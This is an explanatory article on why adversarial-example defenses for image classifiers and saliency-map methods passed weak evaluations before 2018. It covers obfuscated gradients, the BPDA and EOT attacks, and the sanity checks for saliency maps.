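# The 2018 evaluation failures of adversarial defenses and saliency maps

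## What did the two fields claim before 2018, and how did they check it?

Adversarial defenses aim to keep a neural network's answers correct when someone tampers slightly with the input. Saliency maps aim to show which parts of an input mattered to an answer. Both are applied to neural networks of several kinds, but usually ones that classify images. Work on both grew quickly after 2013, and in 2018 researchers in each field learned that their usual tests were too weak to catch failure. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven relied on an effect that makes attacks fail without making the network safe, and better attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that some widely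 used saliency methods produce nearly the same map for a trained network as for one with random weights.

### The input gradient

An image classifier takes an image's pixel values and returns a score for each class, such as each of the ten digits. A deep neural network computes these scores through a chain of layers, each of which multiplies the previous layer's output by a set of weights and then applies a simple nonlinear function. The softmax function turns the raw final scores, called logits, into probabilities that add up to one. The loss, J(θ, x, y), measures how badly a network with weights θ does on an input x whose correct label is y. It is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to y. Training repeatedly computes how J would change if each weight changed slightly, then adjusts the weights to reduce J.

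Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes how the loss changes with each weight, can also be applied to the pixels while the weights stay fixed. A single backward pass through the network then gives one number for every pixel and color channel, which measures how fast the loss, or the score of some class, would change if that value increased slightly. Together, these numbers are called the input gradient.

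In a linear model with score S(x) = w·x + b, the input gradient is w, and the size of each weight shows how much the corresponding pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but near any one image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the input gradient. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used this reasoning to introduce the original gradient saliency map, made by taking the derivative of a class's logit at the image, keeping the largest absolute value across the color channels at each pixel, and drawing the result as a picture.

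A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, looked at the linear model from an attacker's side. Suppose an attacker may change each pixel by at most ε. The change that raises w·x the most is ε·sign(w), which pushes every pixel by the full allowance, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. With n pixels and weights of average size m, the score rises by εmn. No pixel ever moves by more than ε, yet the total effect grows with the size of the image. For a digit image of 784 pixels, with m = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the score moves by 7.84. For deep networks they put the gradient of the loss in the place of w:

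x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

They named this the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM.

Simonyan and colleagues described their map as marking the pixels that need the least change to affect the score the most, a description that also fits the pixels to attack. FGSM takes the gradient of the loss and keeps only the sign of each entry, while the saliency map takes the gradient of a single logit and keeps only the size of each entry. The two gradients are related, because for cross-entropy the gradient of the loss equals the average of all the logits' gradients, weighted by the softmax probabilities, minus the gradient of the correct class's logit. One early attack, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), is named after saliency maps.

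### What a defense promises

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit ε, so that a model misclassifies it. FGSM produced them with little computation. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small gray images of handwritten digits. With ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), one type of network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, compared with about 1% of ordinary ones. Its average confidence in the wrong answers was 97.6%. In their best-known demonstration, a much smaller ε of 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, changed a large network's answer on a photograph.

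A claim that a defense works needs a threat model, which specifies the attacks the defense is meant to withstand. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a threat model covers the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and without one a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. The attacker's goal may be to cause any error (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). A white-box attacker knows the model, its weights and the defense, including the distribution of any random numbers the defense draws when it runs, but not the draws themselves. A black-box attacker sees only the model's output, sometimes just a label.

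To limit the attacker's capabilities, most image research sets a perturbation budget, also written ε, the largest change that the threat model allows. The most common version limits every pixel separately. Several of the 2018 defenses were claimed to hold at ε = 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, which means that no pixel value may change by more than about 8 of its 256 levels. Other defenses limit the overall Euclidean distance between the original and altered images. Carlini and colleagues admit that either limit is a crude stand-in for "looks the same to a person". They defend it because it makes robustness a well-defined quantity, and because a model that fails under such a narrow limit will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones.

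The main measure of a defense is its robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the worst change within the budget. Nobody can search all of those changes for a network of realistic size, so researchers run a particular attack and count the inputs that the model still classifies correctly. The result is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, so a weak attack can make a defense look more robust than it is.

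FGSM takes a single step, and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) recounts how later work found that it understates a model's worst-case vulnerability. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller ones:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π pulls any pixel that has strayed beyond the budget back to the nearest permitted value. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the center of a theory. They wrote the attacker's and the defender's problems as one formula,

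min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of J(θ, x + δ, y) ],

in which S is the set of permitted changes. The attacker solves the inner problem and the defender the outer one, by training on the adversarial examples that PGD finds. To see whether PGD could be trusted with the inner problem, they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, while granting that isolated worse points might exist. Their best networks kept 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small color photographs in ten classes, against the strongest attacks they tried. The second figure is low, but it came with a stated class of attacks. Earlier defenses, they complained, gave no good understanding of what they guaranteed. By 2025, according to *Adversarial Robustness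 of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), PGD had become the standard benchmark attack for testing defenses.

However, designers tuned each standard attack on the models that existed at the time, so a new defense may happen to make it fail. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask for adaptive attacks, which are designed after the defense is fully specified, using knowledge of how it works. They consider surviving non-adaptive attacks necessary but of "very limited utility" as evidence.

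### Early warnings about defenses

Before 2018, researchers who proposed a defense also chose the attacks used to test it. They often chose FGSM or JSMA, which were quick to run but weak. This was not dishonest, since both attacks were well known and publicly described. But high robust accuracy could result from either a robust model or an unsuitable attack, and readers could not tell which from the published number.

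Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, named the second cause gradient masking, which occurs when a defense leaves a model without useful gradients but still vulnerable. To get around it, they sent inputs to the target model, recorded the labels it returned, and trained a substitute network on them. An attacker can compute the substitute's gradients directly, and adversarial examples that fool the substitute tend to fool the target as well. Using only the labels from a network hosted by the company MetaMind, they got it to misclassify 84.24% of their adversarial examples.

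They then tried the method on two defenses. Defensive distillation, which trains a network on the softened outputs of an earlier one, held up well against FGSM run directly on the defended network but failed against adversarial examples from a substitute. They attributed this to distillation shrinking the gradients near the training images, whereas the substitute was not distilled and keeps its gradients. The other defense was adversarial training with FGSM. When a network was trained on changes of size 0.15, direct attacks of size 0.3 succeeded 10.12% of the time, but examples from the substitute succeeded 38.54% of the time. An attacker who knows less should not do better, and when this happens the direct attack is probably failing to find adversarial examples that exist. Training on changes of size 0.3 nearly closed the gap at that attack size (0.91% against 1.31%), so adversarial training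 could do more than mask gradients if the training examples were strong enough.

*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) lists gradients that are too small, too noisy or point in the wrong direction as forms of gradient masking. It stresses that defenders may cause any of these without intending to or knowing it.

The broadest warning came from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017). By then, many researchers had given up on classifying adversarial examples correctly and were trying to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner tested ten such detectors from seven recent papers against up to three attackers: one who does not know that the detector exists, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows the scheme but not the trained detector. A strong iterative attack showed six of the ten to be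 much less effective than believed, even when the attacker did not know about the detector. Against the fully informed attacker, five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

Metzen and colleagues built a detector that used the outputs of a network's inner layers. Carlini and Wagner found that it caught 99% of FGSM and JSMA examples. The best version they could train caught 81% of examples from their own stronger attack, but it also raised a false alarm on 28% of ordinary images. They had trouble training it, and a more skilled team might have done somewhat better. Still, an attack designed to evade the detector defeated it outright, with changes that no human viewer would notice.

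For an informed attack, they usually combined the classifier and detector into one function with an extra class, "adversarial", whose score was higher than all the others exactly when the detector flagged the image. They then ran an ordinary targeted attack on this function. If the attack got an image assigned to a normal class, the image had fooled both the classifier and the detector.

The recipe did not always work. Feinman and colleagues had proposed running a network many times with a random part of its units switched off, and rejecting inputs on which the answers vary. This detector still caught 60% of the examples from Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack. They found that gradient descent worked poorly on the detector's uncertainty score, so they dropped the score, sampled several fixed versions of the random network, and searched for a change that fooled all of them together.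 That attack succeeded 98% of the time. It needed larger changes, about five times larger on CIFAR-10, though still imperceptible there, and they called this detector the only one of the ten that they had not completely broken. If they had stopped after the first attack, the detector would have looked far better than it was, even though the attacker knew all about it.

Another detector relied on a quirk of the MNIST dataset. Hendrycks and Gimpel had observed that adversarial digits differ from natural ones in certain statistical components. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the image borders, where natural pixels are almost always exactly zero and attacks introduce small nonzero values. They found no such difference on CIFAR-10.

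Based on these cases, they advised researchers to use the strongest known attacks, show that an attacker who knows the defense fails, report false alarms, test on more than MNIST, and release their code. Most of the papers they examined had done none of this. By early 2018, Athalye and colleagues write, testing against strong iterative attacks such as PGD had become standard practice. New defenses then seemed to survive those attacks too, many because of designs whose gradients were missing or wrong, varied at random, or vanished or exploded.

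### How saliency papers made their case

A defense fails when someone produces an image that fools it. An error in a saliency map is much harder to define, because nobody has the correct map to compare it with. Annotators can outline the boat in a photograph, but the outline only shows where the boat is, not what the network used to recognize it. A network may well recognize boats by the water around them. The correct map would then highlight the water, and a map that highlighted the boat would be wrong even though it matched the annotators' outline.

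Saliency methods also don't all measure the same quantity. The plain gradient measures how the score responds to a tiny change in each pixel. Integrated gradients, a later method, adds up gradients along a path from a blank "baseline" image to the real one, which measures each pixel's contribution relative to the baseline. The two methods can therefore give different values for the same pixel without either being wrong.

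Researchers could show examples of their saliency maps. Simonyan and colleagues printed maps for randomly selected test images, and the bright regions tended to fall on the object. They also used their maps to enter an object-finding competition. They took the brightest 5% of pixels in each map as a sample of the object and the dimmest 30% as a sample of the background, let a color-segmentation program fill in the rest, and drew a box around the result. Their five guesses per image missed the correct box for 46.4% of the images, against 29.9% for the winner, which, unlike their method, had been trained on object locations. The score is respectable for a by-product of classification, but it is only indirect evidence about the maps, because the segmentation program helped locate the object and the competition rewarded finding the object regardless of what the network had relied on.

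Later methods altered the gradient in various ways, and Adebayo and colleagues describe them as "often guided by visual appeal on image data". SmoothGrad, for example, averages the maps of many noisy copies of an image to get a cleaner picture. Adebayo and colleagues also list earlier numerical checks. Samek and colleagues, and Montavon and colleagues, disturbed parts of the input to judge how good a map was. Dabkowski and Gal measured how much relevant information a map captured, and others scored maps on finding objects. None of these checks compared a map with the one a different network would give for the same image. Mahendran and Vedaldi had come close by showing that some maps depend little on which neuron they are meant to explain, and in 2017 two groups showed how to manipulate maps.

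Judging saliency maps by eye had another drawback. An edge detector traces outlines in an image without using a network or training data. Adebayo and colleagues found that its output looked strikingly similar to some common saliency maps.

### The events of 2018

- 29 January: ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, announced which papers it had accepted. They included the nine defenses that Athalye and colleagues went on to test, each of which claimed robustness to white-box attack without offering a mathematical proof.
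- February: Athalye, Carlini and Wagner posted their preprint on obfuscated gradients. According to a press report on Zeus News, Athalye, then a first-year graduate student at MIT, had put up a web page claiming to have broken seven of the new papers three days after the conference announced its selection.
- 30 April to 3 May: ICLR met in Vancouver. Its workshop track included the first version of the saliency result. In it Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, reported that networks with random weights produce explanations much like those of trained ones.
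- June: Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, replied to the workshop paper in *A Note about* (2018).
- 28 June: the International Conference on Machine Learning named its best papers, as Synced's *ICML 2018 Announces Best Paper Awards* (2018) reported the next day. The obfuscated gradients paper was one of two winners on the list that ICML published, out of more than 600 accepted papers. The conference ran from 10 to 15 July in Stockholm.
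- December: the NeurIPS conference presented *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, which replaced the workshop version, extended its experiments and answered the concerns that Sundararajan and Taly had raised.

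## Why did defenses look robust when they were not?

PGD moves an image only in the direction given by the input gradient. If that gradient is zero, wrong or mostly noise, PGD ends with an image that the network still classifies correctly, and the image counts toward robust accuracy. Many defenses from 2017 and 2018 scored high because they made the gradient useless to PGD without removing the adversarial examples.

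Athalye and colleagues named the effect obfuscated gradients and defined it as a kind of gradient masking that results from how a defense is built. Training alone can also mask gradients, when a network happens to learn weights whose gradients point the wrong way. Obfuscated gradients come from something the designer added, such as a rounding step, a random choice or a long loop, though the designer may not have intended the effect. In the slides for their ICML talk, Athalye and colleagues respond to the objection that this is "just gradient masking." They disagree, because otherwise seven of nine ICLR defenses would not have relied on it. Their argument is more about researchers than about definitions, since the literature already treated gradient masking as an incomplete defense and designers still failed to recognize it in their own work.

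"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" describes three kinds of obfuscated gradients: shattered gradients, stochastic gradients, and exploding or vanishing gradients. Its repair for each one changes only how the attacker computes the direction of the next step. The finished image still has to fool the real defense, so a crude repair can make an attack fail but cannot produce a false success.

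### Shattered gradients and BPDA

A shattered gradient is one that does not exist or is incorrect. The cause is often a function g that the designer puts in front of an existing classifier f to clean the input, so that the defended model computes f(g(x)). g might remove noise, compress the image or reduce its number of color levels, but it should leave ordinary images nearly unchanged, so g(x) ≈ x. When g is smooth, an attacker can usually defeat the defense by backpropagating through g and f together, but many designers chose a g that is not smooth.

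A one-pixel image is enough to show the problem. Suppose the defense g rounds the pixel x to the nearest 0.1, and the model changes its answer when the score 10(g(x) − 0.55) is positive. The pixel starts at x = 0.52, and an attacker can change it by at most ε = 0.031. Rounding gives g(x) = 0.5, so the score is −0.5.

The graph of g is a staircase, flat between 0.45 and 0.55 and then jumping to the next flat step. By the chain rule, the gradient of the score is 10 times the slope of g, which is zero at 0.52. PGD therefore adds α · sign(0) = 0 at every step, and the pixel stays at 0.52 however many steps the attacker runs. The model is still vulnerable, because 0.551 is within the budget and rounds to 0.6, which gives a score of +0.5. PGD misses this attack, so the model looks robust in the evaluation.

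Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA, runs the real defense forwards and a smooth stand-in backwards. Because g(x) ≈ x, the simplest stand-in is the identity function, whose slope is 1. The attacker then takes the gradient of f alone, at the point that the cleaning step produces:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x = x̂  ≈  ∇ₓ f(x) at x = g(x̂)

In the example, f has a slope of 10 everywhere, so the estimate at 0.52 is 10 instead of 0. Because the estimate is positive, PGD raises the pixel to 0.551, the most the budget allows, and the answer flips. The score stays at exactly −0.5 until the pixel passes 0.55, so PGD has to get its direction from the stand-in rather than from changes in the model's output.

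Researchers already knew the identity version as the straight-through estimator, a way to train networks with units that have no usable derivative. BPDA generalizes it to any such layer anywhere in a network, if the attacker can find a differentiable function close to that layer. The attacker uses this function only on the backward pass. Athalye and colleagues found that using it on the forward pass too made the attack many times less effective against one ICLR defense and useless against another. The rounding example suggests why. If the threshold moves from 0.55 to 0.62 and the input starts at 0.61, an attacker who drops the rounding will stop at 0.621, where 10(x − 0.62) is positive. The real defense rounds 0.621 back to 0.6, so the answer does not change.

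Each BPDA step is slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more steps than ordinary gradient descent for the errors to average out. Athalye and colleagues generally ran 100 to 10,000 iterations, but they do not count this extra work as protection. They argue that a defense whose adversarial examples take ten seconds each to find is no more robust than one whose examples take one second.

The choice of stand-in also matters, because a BPDA result applies only to the stand-in that was used. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) examines a defense that drops random pixels and fills in the gaps by matrix estimation. Its designers had tested it with BPDA by replacing the whole cleaning step with the identity function. But dropping pixels is differentiable, so a closer approximation would replace only the filling-in, and would also have to deal with the randomness.

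Gradients can also shatter when a defense has no step function. One of the ICLR papers scored images by their distance to their nearest neighbors in a batch. That score has a derivative, but it is computed for the current neighbors, which change as the image changes. Gradient descent then follows a correctly computed gradient in a useless direction.

### Random defenses and EOT

Other defenses make random choices each time they classify an image, for example by randomly resizing or padding it or by switching off random neurons. A single backward pass gives the gradient for one set of random choices, but the defense makes new ones when it classifies the altered image.

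Expectation over Transformation, or EOT, which Athalye and other coauthors had introduced in 2017, aims at the average output instead. The derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives, so

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x)),

where the attacker makes k fresh draws t₁, …, tₖ at every step.

Suppose that, for some pixel, half of the draws give a gradient of +5 and the other half −3. The average is +1, so the attacker should raise the pixel. PGD with one draw per step keeps only the sign, which is positive just half of the time, so the pixel moves up and down with no consistent direction. Averaging 10 draws gives the right sign about 83% of the time, and averaging 30 gives it about 90% of the time, which is enough for steady progress.

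Athalye and colleagues got useful gradients against an ICLR defense that randomly switches off neurons by using ten random draws per attack step. *Stochastic Security* (2020) reports that attackers and defenders alike typically use 10 to 30 draws, and argues that this can be too few. According to the paper, a fair test should treat the randomized model as one fixed classifier, F(x) = E[f(t(x))], whose output is the average over all draws. An attacker should then make enough draws to approximate F well before declaring success.

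If the attacker averages over too few random draws when choosing a step, the attack is weak and the defense looks better than it is. Checking the finished image with too few draws can make the defense look worse than it is, because a wrong answer on one unlucky draw can be counted as a successful attack. To guard against this second mistake, Athalye and colleagues also reported a stricter count, in which an attack succeeds only if the defense gives a wrong answer ten times out of ten.

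Some cleaning steps are both random and non-differentiable. The attacker handles these by combining the two methods, computing a BPDA gradient for each of k random draws and averaging the gradients.

### Long loops and reparameterization

Vanishing and exploding gradients come from defenses that clean an image in a loop, feeding the output of each round into the next. Unrolled, the loop is a very deep network, and backpropagation multiplies in another factor for every round. If each factor is 0.5, the product after 150 rounds is too small for the 32-bit numbers that networks usually use, and the computer stores it as zero. If each factor is 1.5, the product becomes too large to store after about 220 rounds. PGD uses only the sign of a gradient, not its size, but a gradient that has become zero or infinite has no useful sign.

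Reparameterization avoids the loop. Write the defended model as f(g(x)), where g is now the whole loop. The attacker looks for a differentiable function h whose outputs the loop leaves alone:

x = h(z), with g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z

If the preprocessing step g leaves every image h(z) unchanged, then f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z)), so the attacker can search over z and differentiate through h and the classifier f without differentiating through g. For example, a defense for two-pixel images might repeatedly move the two values closer together until they are equal. The attacker chooses h(z) = (z, z). The loop doesn't change an image whose pixels are already equal, so the attacker only needs the gradient of f(z, z). This search covers fewer images, and the attacker must still find one within the perturbation budget around the original.

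Defense-GAN, one of the ICLR defenses, shows what this looks like with real images, and also where it can go wrong. It relies on a generator G, a network that turns a list of numbers z into an image, and on a loop that looks for the generated image closest to the input. Athalye and colleagues took G as their h and searched for the z that minimizes

‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z)).

The squared distance keeps the new image near the original x, ℓ is small when the classifier is wrong, and c sets the balance between the two. The gradient passes through G only once, so it neither vanishes nor explodes, and the search succeeded on every image. But it defeats only an ideal loop. The actual loop is imprecise and shifts even generated images, which breaks the condition g(h(z)) = h(z), so the attack on the actual defense had to use BPDA instead.

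### Thermometer encoding

Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed adversarial examples on how linearly networks behave, and Buckman et al. (2018), in *Thermometer Encoding*, set out to break that linearity. They replaced each color value of each pixel by a row of l digits. Digit k is 1 if the value is greater than k/l, and 0 otherwise:

τ(x)ₖ = 1 if x > k/l, else 0

With ten levels, a pixel value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and brighter values have more ones. A change of 0.031 typically flips one digit or none.

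The encoding is a step function, like the rounding example, so ordinary gradient steps do not work on it. Buckman et al. therefore wrote their own attack, Logit-Space Projected Gradient Ascent (LS-PGA), which searches over the encoded inputs. They also used seven steps of LS-PGA to produce the examples for adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.031, a network with the encoding alone kept 50% accuracy under LS-PGA, and one with both the encoding and adversarial training kept about 80%. In their abstract, they present this as raising the state of the art from 50.00% to 79.16% under the strongest known white-box attack.

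Athalye and colleagues stressed in their talk that the evaluations in the ICLR papers were serious and took up about half of the typical paper. Buckman and coauthors even designed an attack against their own defense, but the attack was not strong.

For BPDA, Athalye and colleagues replaced each digit on the backward pass by a ramp:

τ̂(x)ₖ = min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1)

The ramp is zero up to k/l and then rises with x. Rounding every positive value up to 1 recovers the real digit. The paper writes this rounding as a floor, which must be a slip, since rounding down would turn every digit into 0. The ramp is only a rough stand-in because its slope is 1 for digits that are already on and 0 for those still off, so it doesn't account for the digit that a brighter pixel would switch on next.

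Without adversarial training, BPDA cut the accuracy of the network with thermometer encoding to 1% at ε = 0.015, half the budget, and to 0% at ε = 0.031. The encoding by itself had added no measurable robustness. With adversarial training, Athalye and colleagues first reproduced the reported 80% accuracy under LS-PGA, then brought it down to 30% with BPDA. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training without any encoding kept 47% in the same study, so adding the encoding had made the network easier to fool. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to training on examples from LS-PGA, a comparatively weak attack, which taught the network to resist little more than that attack.

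Buckman and coauthors' own evaluation contained enough evidence to rule out their claim of 80% robust accuracy in the white-box setting before anyone ran BPDA. They had also tried a black-box attack, in which they made adversarial examples on an ordinary adversarially trained network and fed them to the thermometer network. Accuracy dropped to 67%. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, including train another network and use its adversarial examples, so robust accuracy in the white-box setting could be at most 67%.

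The 30% was also an upper bound. *NATTACK* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2019) attacked both thermometer networks without using gradients. The method looks for a cloud of points around the image, all within the budget, whose average loss is good for the attacker. In each round it samples points from the cloud, typically 300, scores them with the real model and shifts the center toward those that scored well. The average over the cloud changes smoothly even where the model's output changes in steps. The attack succeeded on every image against the network that used only the encoding. Against the network that also used adversarial training, it succeeded on 91.2% of the images that the network had classified correctly, compared with 76.1% for the paper's own run of BPDA. That network classifies 88.5% of unaltered images correctly, so its robust accuracy is about 8%.

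| Attack (CIFAR-10, ε = 0.031) | Encoding alone | Encoding with adversarial training | Adversarial training alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| LS-PGA | 50% | 80% | – |
| Black-box, transferred from another network | – | 67% | – |
| BPDA, or PGD where there is no encoding (Athalye and colleagues) | 0% | 30% | 47% |
| Gradient-free search (Li and colleagues) | 0% | about 8% | about 45% |

Some gradient-free attacks would also have failed to expose the defense. Li and colleagues ran ZOO, which estimates the gradient numerically from the model's outputs, and it never succeeded on either thermometer network. The likely reason is that a numerical estimate can be zero too. In the rounding example, the scores at 0.520 and 0.521 are identical, so comparing them gives a gradient of zero, just as backpropagation does. Another black-box attack, which estimates gradients from a wider spread of points, fooled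 the adversarially trained version on 42.3% of images. After Li and colleagues changed how this attack handled the budget, represented the image and scaled the losses, its success rate rose to 90.9%.

### The five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five observations that should not occur if an attack is working properly. A defense paper's reader or author can use them to notice that an attack failed for the wrong reason. In each one, the attack does worse than a method it should beat, or does no better when given an advantage that should help.

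1. One-step attacks do better than iterative ones. An iterative attack could take the same single step and then go on improving. If it ends up behind, it has probably become stuck at a point where the gradient no longer leads anywhere.

2. Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones, although a white-box attacker could use the same methods. Thermometer encoding showed this sign, with 67% against 80%, and so did the defenses on which Papernot and colleagues had tried their substitute networks two years earlier.

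3. Attacks with no limit on the change do not reach 100% success. Without a limit, the attacker may replace a picture of a cat by a picture of a truck. No classifier can withstand that, so whatever accuracy remains comes from a failure of the search. In the rounding example, PGD without a budget still sits at 0.52.

4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none. Their suggested test draws 100,000 points or more within the budget. Blind guessing is a very inefficient way to search an image with thousands of values, and a working gradient attack should have found such points first. In the rounding example about 1.6% of the permitted values lie above 0.55, so 100 random guesses succeed about 80% of the time, while PGD never does.

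5. A larger budget does not increase success. Every change that a small budget allows is also available under a larger one, so success cannot fall, and with a much larger budget it should clearly rise. A curve that stays flat as ε grows means that the attack is not using the room it has.

As with a sanity check, a sign from this list counts against an evaluation, but the absence of signs does not prove it sound. Athalye and colleagues warn that the signs "may not perfectly characterize all cases of masked gradients". The fourth sign, for example, can fail to appear even when a model is vulnerable. If an attacker must push ten pixels over a step at once, and each has the 1.6% chance from the rounding example, a random guess succeeds about once in a billion billion tries. Sampling 100,000 points would almost certainly find nothing, although the model would be just as vulnerable as before.

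Many researchers still ruled out obfuscated gradients because none of the five signs on the list had appeared. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cites a series of papers that did this and gives a counterexample, parametric noise injection, which adds random noise to a network's weights or activations and learns during training how much to add. The paper that introduced this defense had reported none of the signs.

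Popovic and colleagues adversarially trained networks with and without the noise on photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection. At a budget of 4/255, one network kept 50.94% accuracy under ten-step PGD without noise and 60.60% with it, an apparent gain of almost ten points. When they averaged the gradient over 25 draws per step, as EOT prescribes, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.50%. The same reversal occurred in all 16 noisy networks they tested, each of which fell below its noise-free counterpart under PGD with EOT. For four of the five signs, they relied on the inventors' report instead of repeating the tests, but in their own results, PGD did beat the one-step attack, as it should.

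The noise weakens PGD without stopping it. The attack still succeeds more often with more steps or a larger budget, as expected, but every measured accuracy is too high. The five signs can miss an attack weakened in this way, although they do detect one that has broken down. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding EOT to the tests and concede that even this will not catch every case.

Arguments of this kind still appear. *MPD-SGR* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defense for spiking networks, whose neurons send out pulses when an internal voltage crosses a threshold. Because a neuron either sends a pulse or doesn't, its output changes in steps, and both training and attacks depend on smooth approximations of the gradient. Black-box attacks did less damage than white-box ones, which the paper says suggests that the robustness does not come from obfuscation. *Improving Adversarial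 Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) draws the same conclusion because its defense's advantage over the baseline holds steady as the attack gets stronger. Both defenses may be sound, but noise injection also passed the black-box comparison, and an attack using a different gradient approximation might work better against the spiking network.

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), by contrast, states that its model obfuscates gradients because it contains a partly discrete step. The evaluation therefore takes gradients from smooth surrogate models, adds a strong attack that needs no gradients, and reports the lowest accuracy under any single attack. Athalye and colleagues had recommended a stricter method, which counts an image as safe only if it survives every attack. If two attacks each fool the model on a different half of the images, accuracy is 50% by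 the paper's method and 0% by the stricter one.

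## Was the count of seven defenses out of nine fair?

The count by Athalye and colleagues was fair for the claim in their final paper, but that claim is narrower than "seven out of nine" suggests. The count measures how many white-box claims from a single conference failed, not how robust each network was. One of the seven attacks also later turned out to be faulty.

### How they chose and attacked the nine

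In the slides for their ICML talk, Athalye and colleagues counted 13 defense papers at ICLR 2018. They left two "certified" defenses out of the case study because these came with security proofs, and a third because it was claimed to be robust only to black-box attacks. These exclusions are reasonable, since no attack covered by a sound proof can succeed, and a white-box attack can't refute a claim about black-box attackers. The nine defenses studied and the three excluded account for only 12 of the 13 papers. Even if every paper outside the nine was sound, seven failures would still be more than half of the 13.

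They attacked each defense under the threat model in its own paper. Adversarial examples that exceeded the stated budget would not contradict the paper's claim, though imperceptible ones are often easy to find. They also used each paper's own datasets, but if a paper covered both MNIST and a harder dataset, they tested only the harder one. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they attacked the whole test set and counted any wrong answer as a success. On ImageNet, they attacked 1,000 random images and required the network to give one particular wrong label, which is harder to achieve. They considered ordinary errors less meaningful there, since mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman is a minor error.

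Only four of the nine papers had released complete code at the time. Athalye and colleagues wrote their own versions of the defenses and published them along with the attacks.

The table compares the accuracy that the designers claimed with the accuracy that Athalye and colleagues measured. Most of the claimed figures are as Athalye and colleagues reported them. Those for pruning and adversarial training come from RobustML, a public list of defenses that the talk recommended for tracking progress. The figure for Defense-GAN comes from *The Robust Manifold Defense* (Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017). An asterisk marks defenses that their designers also combined with adversarial training, and the table gives the results without that training.

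| Defense | Idea | Dataset and budget | Claimed accuracy | After attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding* | Turn each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 50% | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) | Detect adversarial examples by their distances to neighboring inputs | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | No accuracy claim | 5% |
| Input transformations* | Clean the image, for example by compressing it or rebuilding it from patches | ImageNet, smallest Euclidean budget in the original paper | Over 60% | 0% |
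| Stochastic activation pruning | Switch off random neurons, mostly weakly active ones | CIFAR-10, about 0.015 | 51% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding* | Change the image's size and position at random | ImageNet, 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend* | Move the image toward a more probable one | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replace the image with the closest one that a generator can make | MNIST, 0.005 (Euclidean, per pixel) | 96% | 55% |
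| Adversarial training | Train on examples found by PGD | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 46% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Train on examples made against an earlier network | CIFAR-10, 0.015 | 16% | 15% |

RobustML lists higher claims for two of these defenses, 70% for PixelDefend and 86% for random resizing and padding, probably because those claims refer to different attacks or underlying networks. Athalye and colleagues compared their results with the lower figures, so they did not exaggerate the drops. For pruning, however, their summary gives 0% at a budget of 0.031, about twice the budget of the 51% claim, so the 9% in the table is the fairer comparison.

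### The two defenses that kept their claims

Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training kept 47% accuracy under attack, and they had already reported a figure that low. Athalye and colleagues believe that this defense does not obfuscate gradients, because gradient attacks on it sometimes succeed and the original evaluation included every test on their list of warning signs. They also note that adversarial training had proved difficult on ImageNet, and that training on changes capped per pixel gives only limited protection against changes measured in other ways.

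In cascade adversarial training, the designer makes adversarial examples against one network with an iterative attack, adds them to the training data, and trains a second network using only single-step attacks, which take little compute. Its designers claimed 16% accuracy at a budget of 0.015, where Mądry and colleagues' method keeps over 70%. Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claim, and they say the claimed accuracy was low because the designers had correctly run a strong attack on their own defense.

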